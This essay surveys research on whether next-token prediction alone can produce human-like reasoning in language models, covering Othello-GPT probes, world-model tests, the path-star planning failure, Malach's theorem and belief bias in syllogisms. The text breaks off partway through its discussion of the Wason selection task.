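# Whether next-token prediction alone can produce human-like reasoning, and whether training data explains how models reason

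## The two questions and the terms they need

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers train it by adjusting its numerical parameters, called weights, on billions or trillions of words until the probabilities fit the text. This procedure includes no explicit rules of logic or arithmetic, yet the resulting systems solve mathematical problems, write working programs and draw conclusions from premises. Researchers disagree about where this ability comes from and how closely it resembles human reasoning. They also don't all define reasoning the same way. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *The rise of reasoning machines* (2025), defines it broadly as drawing conclusions by making inferences from observations, which is adequate for most purposes.

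The disagreement contains two questions. One is whether training on next-token prediction alone can produce human-like reasoning. The other is whether inspecting the training data explains how a model reasons. Answering the first does not answer the second. Even if training on text alone can produce the reasoning, the text may not explain it. For example, many different procedures for adding numbers agree with every correct sum on the web, so inspecting those pages would not show which procedure a given network learned. Suppose instead that prediction is not enough, and that a model only repeats solutions it has stored. Finding those solutions in the training data would completely explain its answers, although few people would call the performance human-like reasoning.

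### Next-token prediction

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in a text the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training compares these probabilities with the token that really comes next. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Large Language Models* (2026) gives the measure of error, the cross-entropy loss, which for a single position reduces to

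loss at position t = −log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ)

Here wₜ₊₁ is the token that actually follows, and w₁ to wₜ are the tokens before it. The general form of the loss sums over the whole vocabulary, but every token except the correct one has weight zero in that sum. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.25, the loss is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39 nats. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is about 0.69 nats, and at a probability of 1 it is zero.

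The training program averages this loss over a batch of text and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average. It then repeats this with the next batch, always giving the model the true text as input rather than the model's own guesses. No one has to label the text, because the next word is the right answer.

A small example shows how this relates to reasoning. Suppose a sentence says that one child has 47 stamps, another has 38, and together they have 85, where "85" is one token. A model that has learned only that a two-digit number comes next spreads its probability evenly over 90 candidates and has a loss of ln 90, about 4.5 nats. A model that can add, and gives "85" a probability of 0.9, has a loss of about 0.11. Training therefore favours any internal computation that yields the sum. Because the loss depends only on the probability given to the right token,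 training does not favour addition over a stored table of sums if both give that token the same probability.

### The stages of training and the word "alone"

Pretraining, the first and largest stage, is next-token prediction on a very large body of text, most of it from the web. Many developers now follow it with mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on selected text. In the version described in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), the objective stays the same while the range of data narrows. These stages produce a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training covers everything developers do to the model afterwards, including fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a checker rewards the correct ones.

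*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of developing a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens and mid-training used 100 billion, followed by a shorter stage on long documents. For the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters, base training took about 47 days and post-training took about nine.

Many models now also write a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that come before a final answer. They generate these steps by next-token prediction too. Each step becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next token, so the model can use earlier results in later calculations and doesn't have to work out the whole answer in one pass.

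The claim that next-token prediction *alone* produces reasoning can be read in several ways. One reading is about the stage of training and covers only base models. This excludes the systems most people have used, because the leading models all receive post-training. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* (2024) dates the change to ChatGPT in 2022, which OpenAI trained further by reinforcement learning on human ratings. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) conclude in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that it is now often wrong to describe language models as trained only to predict the next token, but they add that the vast majority of data and computation still goes into pretraining. That may be out of date for some companies. In November 2025, in an interview that Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever*, the OpenAI co-founder said, based on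 what he had seen people write on Twitter, that developers now spend more computation on reinforcement learning than on pretraining.

Fine-tuning on example answers uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, as *Large Language Models* notes. It therefore counts as part of "next-token prediction alone" if the phrase is defined by the training objective, but not if it refers only to the pretraining stage.

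"Training data" is harder to define than either of those terms. Ordinary web text contains little explicit reasoning, according to *It's All Training* (2026), and many leading laboratories have begun to add reasoning traces (worked solutions written by other models) to the pretraining mix. *K2-V2* (2025) describes collecting more than 250 million mathematical problems for mid-training and having existing models generate the solutions. In *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), about half of the reasoning data in mid-training is synthetic, and Olmo 3's mid-training mix also includes reasoning traces. *It's All Training* goes furthest by merging pretraining, mid-training and post-training into a single stage, using a synthetic corpus built from 58,698 Wikipedia articles.

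If the model that wrote the traces learned to reason through reinforcement learning, a second model can pick up the same habits by predicting those traces token by token. The second model is then trained by next-token prediction alone, but its ability comes partly from the first model's reinforcement learning. The strict reading of "alone" allows only next-token training on text that people wrote, with no further training, while the loose reading allows next-token training on any text. A good deal of recent evidence concerns the loose reading, and success there is weak evidence for the strict one.

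### What "human-like" and "explain" can mean

Claims that language models reason like humans should distinguish between the models' answers, errors and process, because a system can be human-like in one and not in the others. A pocket calculator, for example, gives the answers a careful person would give, but it doesn't make human slips, such as forgetting to carry a one, and it works in binary, which almost nobody does in their head.

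Agreement in answers is the easiest to establish and the least informative, since any correct method gives the same answer to a sum. Shared errors are more informative. There are many ways to be wrong, so a system that makes the same mistakes as people on the same problems may be using the same process. This inference is weaker for language models because their training text contains people's mistakes, and a model could reproduce a common mistake without going through whatever leads people to make it. Agreement in process is the strongest claim and the hardest to check, in large part because so little is known about the process in people.

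People disagree about whether the process matters. Lambert compares human reasoning to the flight of birds, which showed early inventors that flight was possible, although the machines that eventually flew did it differently. He thinks a useful definition of reasoning should cover both people and machines. People also disagree about whether a written chain of thought is evidence of reasoning. Sceptics object that a coherent chain can come from the same pattern completion as the answer, and so is no sign of reasoning inside the network. Interconnects agrees that the appearance of a chain proves nothing, but treats models' use of chains to solve real tasks as evidence. That reply is reasonable if the question is whether models reason, but it does not address whether they reason as people do.

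"Explain" is just as loose. Suppose a model answers correctly that 47 and 38 make 85.

- An explanation from data names the training documents that gave the model this ability. Researchers can estimate each document's contribution, which is called data attribution, or remove documents, train again and compare the two models.
- An explanation from components says what the network computes on the way to the answer, and which of its parts do the work: single neurons, for instance, or attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another.
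- An explanation from behaviour comes from varying the question. If errors multiplied with the number of carries, that would suggest a column-by-column method, whatever the machinery behind it.

None of them replaces the others. Documents can explain why a model is able to add without showing how it adds. A full account of the components can explain how, but not why training produced that arrangement rather than another. A pattern in behaviour usually fits more than one mechanism. Sutskever, whose argument for prediction comes next, is confident about one question but not the other. In the 2025 interview with Patel, he called pretraining very difficult to reason about because it is so hard to understand how a model relies on its pretraining data.

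### Three positions on whether prediction is enough

Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made his argument in March 2023, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether next-token prediction could ever surpass human performance. He argued that the statistics of text depend on the people who wrote it and the world they wrote about. To predict text well enough, a system therefore has to capture whatever produces those statistics, including people's thoughts, feelings and ideas. He also argued that such a system could work out what a person wiser than any real author would do, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

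An early result is consistent with this. As The New Atlantis recounts, Alec Radford of OpenAI trained a model in 2017 to predict the next character in a database of 82 million Amazon reviews. The model learned to track whether a review was favourable, although nobody had asked for that. Tracking this helps with prediction because angry and happy reviews continue differently.

The argument depends heavily on what counts as "well enough". It is most persuasive for a near-perfect predictor, and it does not establish how close any actual network comes. A network can lower its loss a long way by learning surface regularities before causes begin to matter. Sutskever also did not claim that pretraining would do everything. In the same interview he said the models of the day were bad at multi-step reasoning without writing out the steps but quite good at it when allowed to "think out loud", and he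 expected dedicated training to improve them. In November 2025 he told Patel that models generalize dramatically worse than people.

The best-known argument on the other side is older and comes from Bender and Koller (2020). In *Climbing towards NLU*, they define form as any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They represent meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to evoke. Understanding means getting from e to i. They argue that a system that has seen only expressions has too little information to learn how they pair with intents, however many it sees.

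Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded English speakers. Once it can predict one speaker's replies well enough, it cuts the cable and takes his place. It handles small talk, and stock praise is still enough when the other speaker describes a coconut catapult she has invented. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick. In a second example, a model is trained on all the Java code on GitHub, with no inputs or outputs, and then asked to run a program. Bender and Koller admit that this test is absurdly unfair, but they think the unfairness shows what the training data lack.

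Sutskever and his opponents use nearly the same metaphor for text. Bender and Koller describe the messages on the cable as a projection of the speakers' intents, and Sutskever has described pretraining data as the world projected by people onto text. They disagree about whether a learner can work back from the text to the intents or the world behind it. Bender and Koller respond to the suggestion that a vast amount of text might be enough by arguing that people constantly have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many responses. Their argument doesn't cover a learner that generalizes to messages it has never seen, and whether next-token training produces such a learner is an empirical question.

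The argument is also narrower than its reputation suggests. It is about meaning, and a theorem prover can draw valid conclusions from symbols without access to what they refer to, so one could accept the argument and still expect prediction to produce sound written inference. It covers only systems trained purely on string prediction, which excludes most post-trained models. Bender and Koller also allow that some text carries partial grounding, such as unit tests in Java code, which pair inputs with outputs, although they think a learner would need help from its developers to use them.

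Hussain and colleagues exempt this kind of argument from their criticism because its proponents explain what is missing and why. They object to the bare assertion that a language model is "just" a next-token predictor and so cannot think. They argue that a simple objective need not produce a simple system, since by the same logic human beings are "just next-child producers", because evolution selected for reproduction and nothing else. They add that several respected theories of the brain also make prediction fundamental, and that people make elementary mistakes too, so anyone who dismisses models on either ground must explain why the same objection doesn't apply to people.

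The analogy with evolution removes a bad reason for denying that next-token prediction alone can produce human-like reasoning, but it gives little reason to believe that it can. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that the environment in which humans evolved may have been richer than any collection of text. They do not define cognition, and they consider the matter undecided. Their point about post-training also weakens the case for next-token prediction, because if today's leading models are no longer just next-token predictors, their abilities are no longer good evidence of what next-token prediction can do by itself. A cleaner test needs a model trained only on next-token prediction, using data the experimenters know in full, and a task simple enough that they can say in advance what a correct internal representation of it would contain.

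## What small models learn from predicting the next token: Othello and path-finding

Board games and small graphs meet these conditions, and two experiments with them have shaped the debate, though they support opposite conclusions. In one, a network that received only lists of moves in Othello developed a representation of the board. In the other, networks trained to write out a route through a small graph never learned to choose the first step, although a short program could do it.

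### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A move can change squares some distance away, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds each square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on lists of Othello moves, using the ordinary next-token loss. They chose Othello because it is simpler than chess but still has far too many possible games to memorize. The vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the central four, which are filled before play begins. They gave the network no rules and no picture of the board, and nothing in the data marked B4 and C4 as neighbours.

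One version learned from 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves, and another from about 112,000 championship games. On new games, the synthetic version's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorization, Li and colleagues also trained a version without the games that begin with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on those games was 0.02%.

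They then used probes to look for the board inside the network. A probe is a small, separately trained classifier that predicts whether a given square is black, white or empty from the network's activations, the numbers that a layer produces after processing the moves so far. If it predicts well on games it was not trained on, the activations contain that information. A linear probe only takes weighted sums of the activations, while a nonlinear probe has a further layer of computation of its own. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% error on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes were wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

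A successful probe shows that information is present, but the network might not use it. Li and colleagues therefore changed the represented board and checked whether the predicted moves changed with it. In a partial game where E6 held a white disc, for example, they adjusted the activations step by step until the probe classified the disc as black. They had to repeat this at each later layer, because those layers also draw on earlier, unaltered activations and would otherwise partly restore the old board. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board.

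Over 1,000 such cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. Without the intervention, it averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the altered board. The method worked equally well on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This second result is the most persuasive part of the experiment, because the network could not have memorized answers for impossible boards from its training games.

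*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the nonlinear probe, which has its own layer of computation, might work out the board from the moves instead of reading a board that the network had already worked out. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of this doubt by replacing the labels black and white with "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means the discs of the player whose turn it is. With these labels, a linear probe was right on 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for black and white. They could also flip a square by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer, which left 0.10 errors per position, about the same as the original method.

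The relative coding is sensible because it lets the same rule for capturing discs apply to both players. Li and colleagues had generated every synthetic game themselves, but knowing the training data completely did not show them how the network coded the board. They looked for black and white, as most people would, and concluded that the representation was essentially nonlinear. Correcting this conclusion took further work on the activations.

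Later research has mostly strengthened the finding. An accuracy of 99% could be less impressive than it sounds, because filled squares stay filled and some discs never change colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses as its baseline the score a probe could get from a board on which discs never flipped. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" still closes 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and matched their internal features to the board without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) reports that the directions for different squares and colours share structure, which fits a single representation of the board better than 64 unrelated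 facts.

Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often works out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. This complicates the usual summary, given for instance in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), that the network first updates its board and then uses it to find the legal moves. A simpler rule may be enough as the board fills up, because each remaining empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move. But changing the represented board still changed the predictions late in the game, which suggests that the network uses more than one method side by side.

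Li and colleagues cite Bender and Koller among those who think training on sequences is inherently limiting. Othello-GPT is good evidence against the view that such training can only produce surface correlations. This evidence does not affect Bender and Koller's narrower argument about meaning, because the moves fully determine the state of the board, and the network never has to connect a token with anything outside the game.

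### Accurate predictions without a coherent map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) formalize part of Sutskever's argument about near-perfect predictors. They consider worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as board games and street maps. They prove that a model has recovered the structure of such a world if, after every possible sequence, it allows all the valid next tokens and no others. However, a model that is nearly right about next tokens can still be far from recovering the structure.

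Their example is a variant of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a valid move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Checking single moves would suggest that this program has almost mastered the game.

Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations. Their compression score measures how often a model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. Their distinction scores measure how well it separates sequences that lead to different states. They applied these scores to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions between places in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The training routes were shortest paths, shortest paths with the distances perturbed to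 imitate traffic, or random walks. They also tested detours by replacing some of a model's turns with other valid turns.

| Training routes | Number of routes | Valid next turn | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes when 10% of turns are random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Perturbed shortest paths | 31 million | 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
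| Random walks | 91 million | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

Under normal conditions, the shortest-path model found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of places. A linear probe could identify the current intersection from the model's activations 91% of the time. But the model's directions were not consistent with a single street map. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from the routes of the random-walk model, the best of the three, and it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. They made a second map from correct routes with random mistakes added at the same rate. It looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional mistakes do not explain the result.

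This result is also a reason for caution about Othello-GPT, because a probe can succeed on a network whose behaviour is incoherent. Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the two original Othello models. The synthetic version passed, scoring 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on distinction. The championship version scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall. When they replaced 10% of the moves with random legal ones, the synthetic version still completed 97% of games legally, while the championship version completed only 5%.

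The two networks have the same design and training objective, so the difference must come from the games. Random play reaches many strange positions that expert players avoid. The synthetic set was also far larger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. The Manhattan results hint that more data alone may not be enough, since ten times as many perturbed shortest paths gave no better a map than the plain ones. Most human writing is probably closer to championship play than to random play, because people write with a purpose. If so, the synthetic Othello-GPT results overstate what a model learns from predicting ordinary text.

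The 2024 study also tested large language models on small seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression, often judging the same new statement possible after one set of clues and impossible after an equivalent set. The models tested are now old, and all or nearly all had gone through post-training, so the results are weak evidence about what prediction alone can produce.

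Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ask what a network carries over to a new task. They simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of the planets. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would mean no error at all). They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and used symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to find the law its answers implied. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The network's answers implied a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, one of them being

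F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

The comparison with Newton is somewhat unfair. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was a simple curve around the sun, and Kepler's older geometric rules are enough to predict those. A small planet's path also hardly depends on its own mass, whereas the force on it does, so the force cannot be fully worked out from positions alone. But the positions do show how distance affects the force, and three of the five recovered laws left distance out. The experiment shows that a network can predict orbits extremely well without learning anything that transfers to forces, but not that it would also fail to learn the forces if its predictions depended on them.

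In the same study, Vafa and colleagues also tested models on Othello. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned models on a few labelled games, and checked whether the models made the same prediction for different games that reach the same board. A pretrained transformer scored 0.70, while one without pretraining scored 0.71. The pretrained transformer was clearly worse at telling different boards apart, scoring 0.62 against 0.84. It tended to make the same prediction for different boards that have the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write out the whole board, its boards were often wrong but still had exactly the right legal moves.

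This result is compatible with the linear probe's 99.6% accuracy because the two tests measure different things. Nanda and colleagues trained their probe on many labelled boards, and its accuracy shows that the board can be read from the model's activations. The 2025 test shows which information fine-tuning picks up from a few examples, and it picked up the information that mattered for the next move. One would expect this because the training loss depends directly only on predicting the next move.

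### The path-star task

The networks in these experiments all predict the next token well, and the argument is over how they do it. But Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, found a task on which next-token training does not even produce a good next-token predictor. The task uses a graph they call a path-star, in which several arms lead out from one start node and never meet. The model receives a list of all the connections in random order, along with the start and a goal at the end of one arm. It must write out the path from start to goal.

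Suppose the start is node 10 and there are five arms:

- 10 → 42 → 7 → 63
- 10 → 15 → 88 → 31
- 10 → 56 → 24 → 90
- 10 → 3 → 71 → 48
- 10 → 67 → 12 → 29

The model receives the arms as 15 separate connections in a jumble, such as "24 to 90", "10 to 15" and "7 to 63", rather than laid out like this. If the goal is 90, the correct answer is 10, 56, 24, 90. The only real decision is whether to go from 10 to 42, 15, 56, 3 or 67. The easy way to decide is to work backwards from 90: 24 leads to 90, 56 leads to 24, and 10 leads to 56.

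During training, the model always receives the correct earlier tokens of the answer, a practice called teacher forcing. The table shows the effect in this example.

| Token to predict | Correct answer so far | Simplest rule that works |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 10 | Trace the arm back from 90 to 24 to 56 |
| 24 | 10, 56 | Find the connection that starts at 56 and copy its other end |
| 90 | 10, 56, 24 | Find the connection that starts at 24 and copy its other end |

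After the first step, the model can predict each step by following one connection, without using the goal. The model learns this rule quickly because it takes a single lookup and is always right. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's facial cues.

Once the model has this rule, its loss on the later tokens is close to zero, and only the first step is left to learn. Guessing among the five arms gives a loss of ln 5, about 1.61 nats, on that token. To do better, the model must chain several lookups together correctly. Getting only some of them right does not help, because one wrong lookup leads to an unrelated part of the graph and the final answer is no better than a guess. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that training then has to search blindly through the possible combinations of steps, whose number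 grows exponentially with the length of the arm. In practice, the models memorized the first step for each training example. On a new graph, they pick one of the five neighbours at random and are right about 1 time in 5.

The experiments match this account. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 graphs until they made no mistakes on the training set. The models were transformers, including a pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, a different kind of network. On new graphs of the same shape, accuracy was about one divided by the number of arms. When given a random first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, even when it missed the goal. In the example, a model given 15 would nearly always continue to 88 and then 31, even though the goal is 90.

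In the path-star task, the model never learned the plan. Its first prediction is wrong four times out of five, and the later ones, which follow connections, are almost always consistent with it. This differs from the problem raised in a more familiar objection to next-token prediction, that errors accumulate as a model generates text. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in 200 tokens is over 86%. That objection assumes the model has learned to predict each token well and makes mistakes only when it carries out a long plan, so checking and backtracking could correct them. In the path-star task, a separate program could rerun the model until an attempt reached the goal, but then the program would be doing the search.

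### Repairs, and whether the task is learnable

The simplest fix is to reverse the answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models to write 90, 24, 56, 10, so that each step needs only one lookup, and even models trained from scratch solved the task. The graphs were the same, and the models were still trained by ordinary next-token prediction. Here, unlike in Othello, the training text does explain a good deal, provided one also considers what the model receives at each step.

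Their other fix replaces the earlier tokens of the answer with a meaningless placeholder during training, so the model has to work out every node from the graph alone. This was too hard for most models, which could not fit even the training data. The method worked on some of the easier graphs, where the model learned the later nodes before the earlier ones, as it would if it were working backwards from the goal.

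Later papers confirmed the basic failure and proposed more fixes. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) again finds chance-level accuracy on path-star graphs of several sizes. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) keeps the next-token objective but edits the training text, copying a later part of the path to an earlier position as a subgoal. Larger models were better at planning ahead in this way. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) adds a second objective, predicting the order in which upcoming tokens will appear. On a graph with five arms and a path length of five, a model trained this way reached perfect accuracy, while models that predicted four future tokens at once failed.

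In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), three methods that train a model to predict additional tokens all made it significantly worse at predicting the next token in short children's stories. A method that fixes path-finding is therefore not necessarily a better way to train a language model.

Bachmann and Nagarajan thought their result cast doubt on next-token prediction for harder tasks too, such as writing a story whose backstory has to be planned before the opening conflict. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, calls this view "unfounded, or at least extremely limited". He first confirmed the failure in small transformers, generating new graphs throughout training so that the models could not memorize a fixed set. The models failed even on graphs with nine nodes. He then showed that minor changes make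 the task learnable.

One of these changes is to hide or replace some of the earlier answer tokens at random, a common way of adding noise to training data. If 56 is hidden in the example above, the model can't predict 24 by following the connection from 56, but it can find 24 by stepping back once from the goal, 90. Stepping back twice gives 56, the first choice that models otherwise fail to learn. Hiding tokens therefore creates easier versions of the hard problem, which the model can learn one after another. Frydenlund thinks the original task is hard mainly because it lacks these intermediate problems, and that preventing the Clever Hans cheat is not strictly necessary.

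Listing each arm's connections in order, though still mixed with those of the other arms, also made the task learnable. The models he used can pass information only forwards through a text, so part of the difficulty comes from their design. A third method, a loss that ranks the nodes still to come above all others, also worked, but it departs further from ordinary next-token prediction.

These results refute the strong claim that standard next-token models cannot learn the task, but the problem remains. Hiding tokens worked less well as the arms grew longer and more numerous, and Frydenlund expects the same of his other methods. His examples are also small, with at most 71 nodes per graph. Together, the findings suggest that the usual way of training on text can keep a model from learning a simple procedure when the answer comes before the steps that would justify it, and that changing the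 data or the training inputs can often make the procedure learnable.

### Malach's theorem and the need for intermediate steps

The success of the reversed path is an instance of a general result. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) proves that for any function a computer can calculate efficiently, there is a set of training texts from which even a very simple next-token predictor can efficiently learn to approximate it. The predictor in the theorem is linear, meaning that each possible token's score is a weighted sum of the inputs. A linear model that must answer in one step cannot determine whether exactly one of two bits is 1. But when it writes intermediate tokens and uses them as further input, it can carry out any efficient program, one small step per token.

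The theorem assumes that the training texts contain those steps. In the proof, each text records the computation from input to answer, and its length grows in proportion to some fixed power of the program's running time. The result does not hold without these records, and Malach points out that no algorithm can efficiently learn all such functions from inputs and answers alone.

His main example is parity. The input is a row of bits, and the answer is whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even, but the learner doesn't know which positions count. A guess that has most of the positions right still predicts the answer no better than chance, so answers alone give almost no guidance. If the text also gives the running result after each bit, the problem splits into easy steps, because when a bit is 1, the running result changes if that position counts and stays the same if it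 doesn't. Malach shows that for *n* bits, a number of intermediate tokens proportional to the logarithm of *n* is enough. He calls the number of tokens a task requires its length complexity, and shows that more powerful models can use fewer tokens but take more computation to train.

He also tested the idea on multiplication. A simple network with 775 million parameters and no attention heads learned to multiply two four-digit numbers from texts that spelled out the whole calculation. It got 96.9% of new products exactly right. GPT-4 had scored 5.3% in an earlier study, though that comparison is now dated. The result is stronger evidence about the value of the written steps than about the network.

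Malach suggests that if some computer program could achieve general intelligence, a next-token predictor could in theory learn it from suitable data. This is correct, but someone or something has to produce that data. The theorem guarantees that a suitable set of texts exists, but not that the web contains it. It therefore strongly supports the loose reading of "next-token prediction alone", which allows synthetic solutions, but gives very little support to the strict reading.

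Some correct records are easier to learn from than others. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) trains small models from scratch to find the shortest path through a graph, with a worked trace before each answer. Some traces follow an efficient method that builds up the answer from the best partial routes. Others follow depth-first search, which pursues one route to the end, then backs up and tries another. With 200,000 examples, the models trained on the inefficient traces did better on new graphs and were more confident about each next token. Next-token training apparently favours steps that are easy to predict from the ones before, even when there are more of them. The study compares this backtracking to what a person reading the graph would do, but the resemblance is loose because the traces came from a search algorithm, not from people.

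## Human-like errors in logic puzzles and ciphers

Unlike the experiments with Othello, street maps and graphs, some studies have compared language models with people by giving both the same problems and examining their mistakes. Mistakes reveal more about the reasoning process than correct answers do. Logic puzzles are useful here because psychologists have known for decades which ones people tend to get wrong.

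### Believable conclusions

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises, and it is valid if the conclusion has to be true whenever the premises are. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, begin with a pair of arguments much like these:

- All students read, and some readers write essays. So some students write essays.
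- All students read, and some readers are professors. So some students are professors.

The two arguments have the same form, and neither is valid, because the readers who write essays, or who are professors, might not include any students. People often accept the first but are much less likely to accept the second. In a 1983 experiment that Lampinen and colleagues cite, participants accepted invalid arguments 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable. They also rejected some valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, though this effect was weaker. Psychologists call this pattern belief bias.

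The researchers tested language models for it by writing new arguments that were unlikely to be in the models' training data. A longer preprint of the study, *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), describes 12 groups of four arguments. The four arguments in each group share three categories and combine valid and invalid forms with believable and unbelievable conclusions. One argument, "all diamonds are gems, some diamonds are transparent, so some gems are transparent", is valid. Its partner, "all diamonds are gems, some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent", is invalid but just as believable. Another set replaces the categories with nonsense words.

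In the first round of the experiment, 625 participants in the UK each answered one question from each of three tasks. The researchers also tested five models, without letting them write a chain of thought. They measured how much the question raised the probability of "valid" and of "invalid" compared with a neutral context, and counted the one with the larger rise as the model's answer. Three of the five were base models: Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained only on next-token prediction, and two sizes of Google's PaLM 2, which was also trained to fill gaps in text. The other two, Flan-PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-3.5, had been fine-tuned to follow instructions.

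People and all five models were more accurate when the believability of the conclusion agreed with the logic (p ≤ 0.01 in every case). Their main error was accepting an argument because its conclusion was believable. Even among arguments of the same type, the ones that people found harder tended to be harder for the models. People and models did well on a simpler task, completing sentences such as "if seas are smaller than puddles, then puddles are…", and believability had no detectable effect on their accuracy there.

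Chinchilla's result matters most for the claim about prediction alone, because it shows that next-token training is enough to produce this human-like error. Flan-PaLM 2 performed much like the larger PaLM 2 model it was tuned from, so instruction tuning made little difference. Other kinds of post-training may have a larger effect. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* reports that such biases appeared in OpenAI's GPT models and then disappeared in ChatGPT, so a post-trained model's errors don't reliably indicate those of its base model.

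But Chinchilla was less human-like in how it used logic. People took more account of the logic when a conclusion was unbelievable, as did the larger PaLM 2 model and both instruction-tuned models, while Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2 model judged mainly by content. When arguments used nonsense words, so that content couldn't help, Chinchilla strongly tended to call every argument valid. Chinchilla, the purest next-token predictor in the study, therefore had the human bias without much of the logical ability that the bias interferes with in people.

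Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible origins for the effect. Models may copy faulty inferences that people have written down, or people and models may both come to rely on believability because it usually helps. Writers nearly always follow "therefore" with something believable, so favouring believable conclusions would improve a model's predictions even if no writer ever made a logical mistake. On this second account, people and models have a similar reason for the bias but could still reach their answers by different processes. The experiment cannot separate the two accounts. Lampinen and colleagues propose changing the training data or the training objective to find out which features matter.

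### The Wason cards

The agreement on syllogisms is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a question with two possible answers leaves only one way to be wrong. The study's third task, the Wason selection task, allows more kinds of mistake. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The participant sees four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, and must choose which to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other.

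The answer is D and 7. A D without a 3 on its back would break the rule, and so would a 7 with a D on its back. Turning over the 3 is pointless because the rule allows other letters to have a 3 too. Most people choose D, but they are much more likely to add the 3 than the 7. They do far better when the rule is familiar. If the cards represent people and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, many participants see that they need to check the person with the beer and the 16-year-old.

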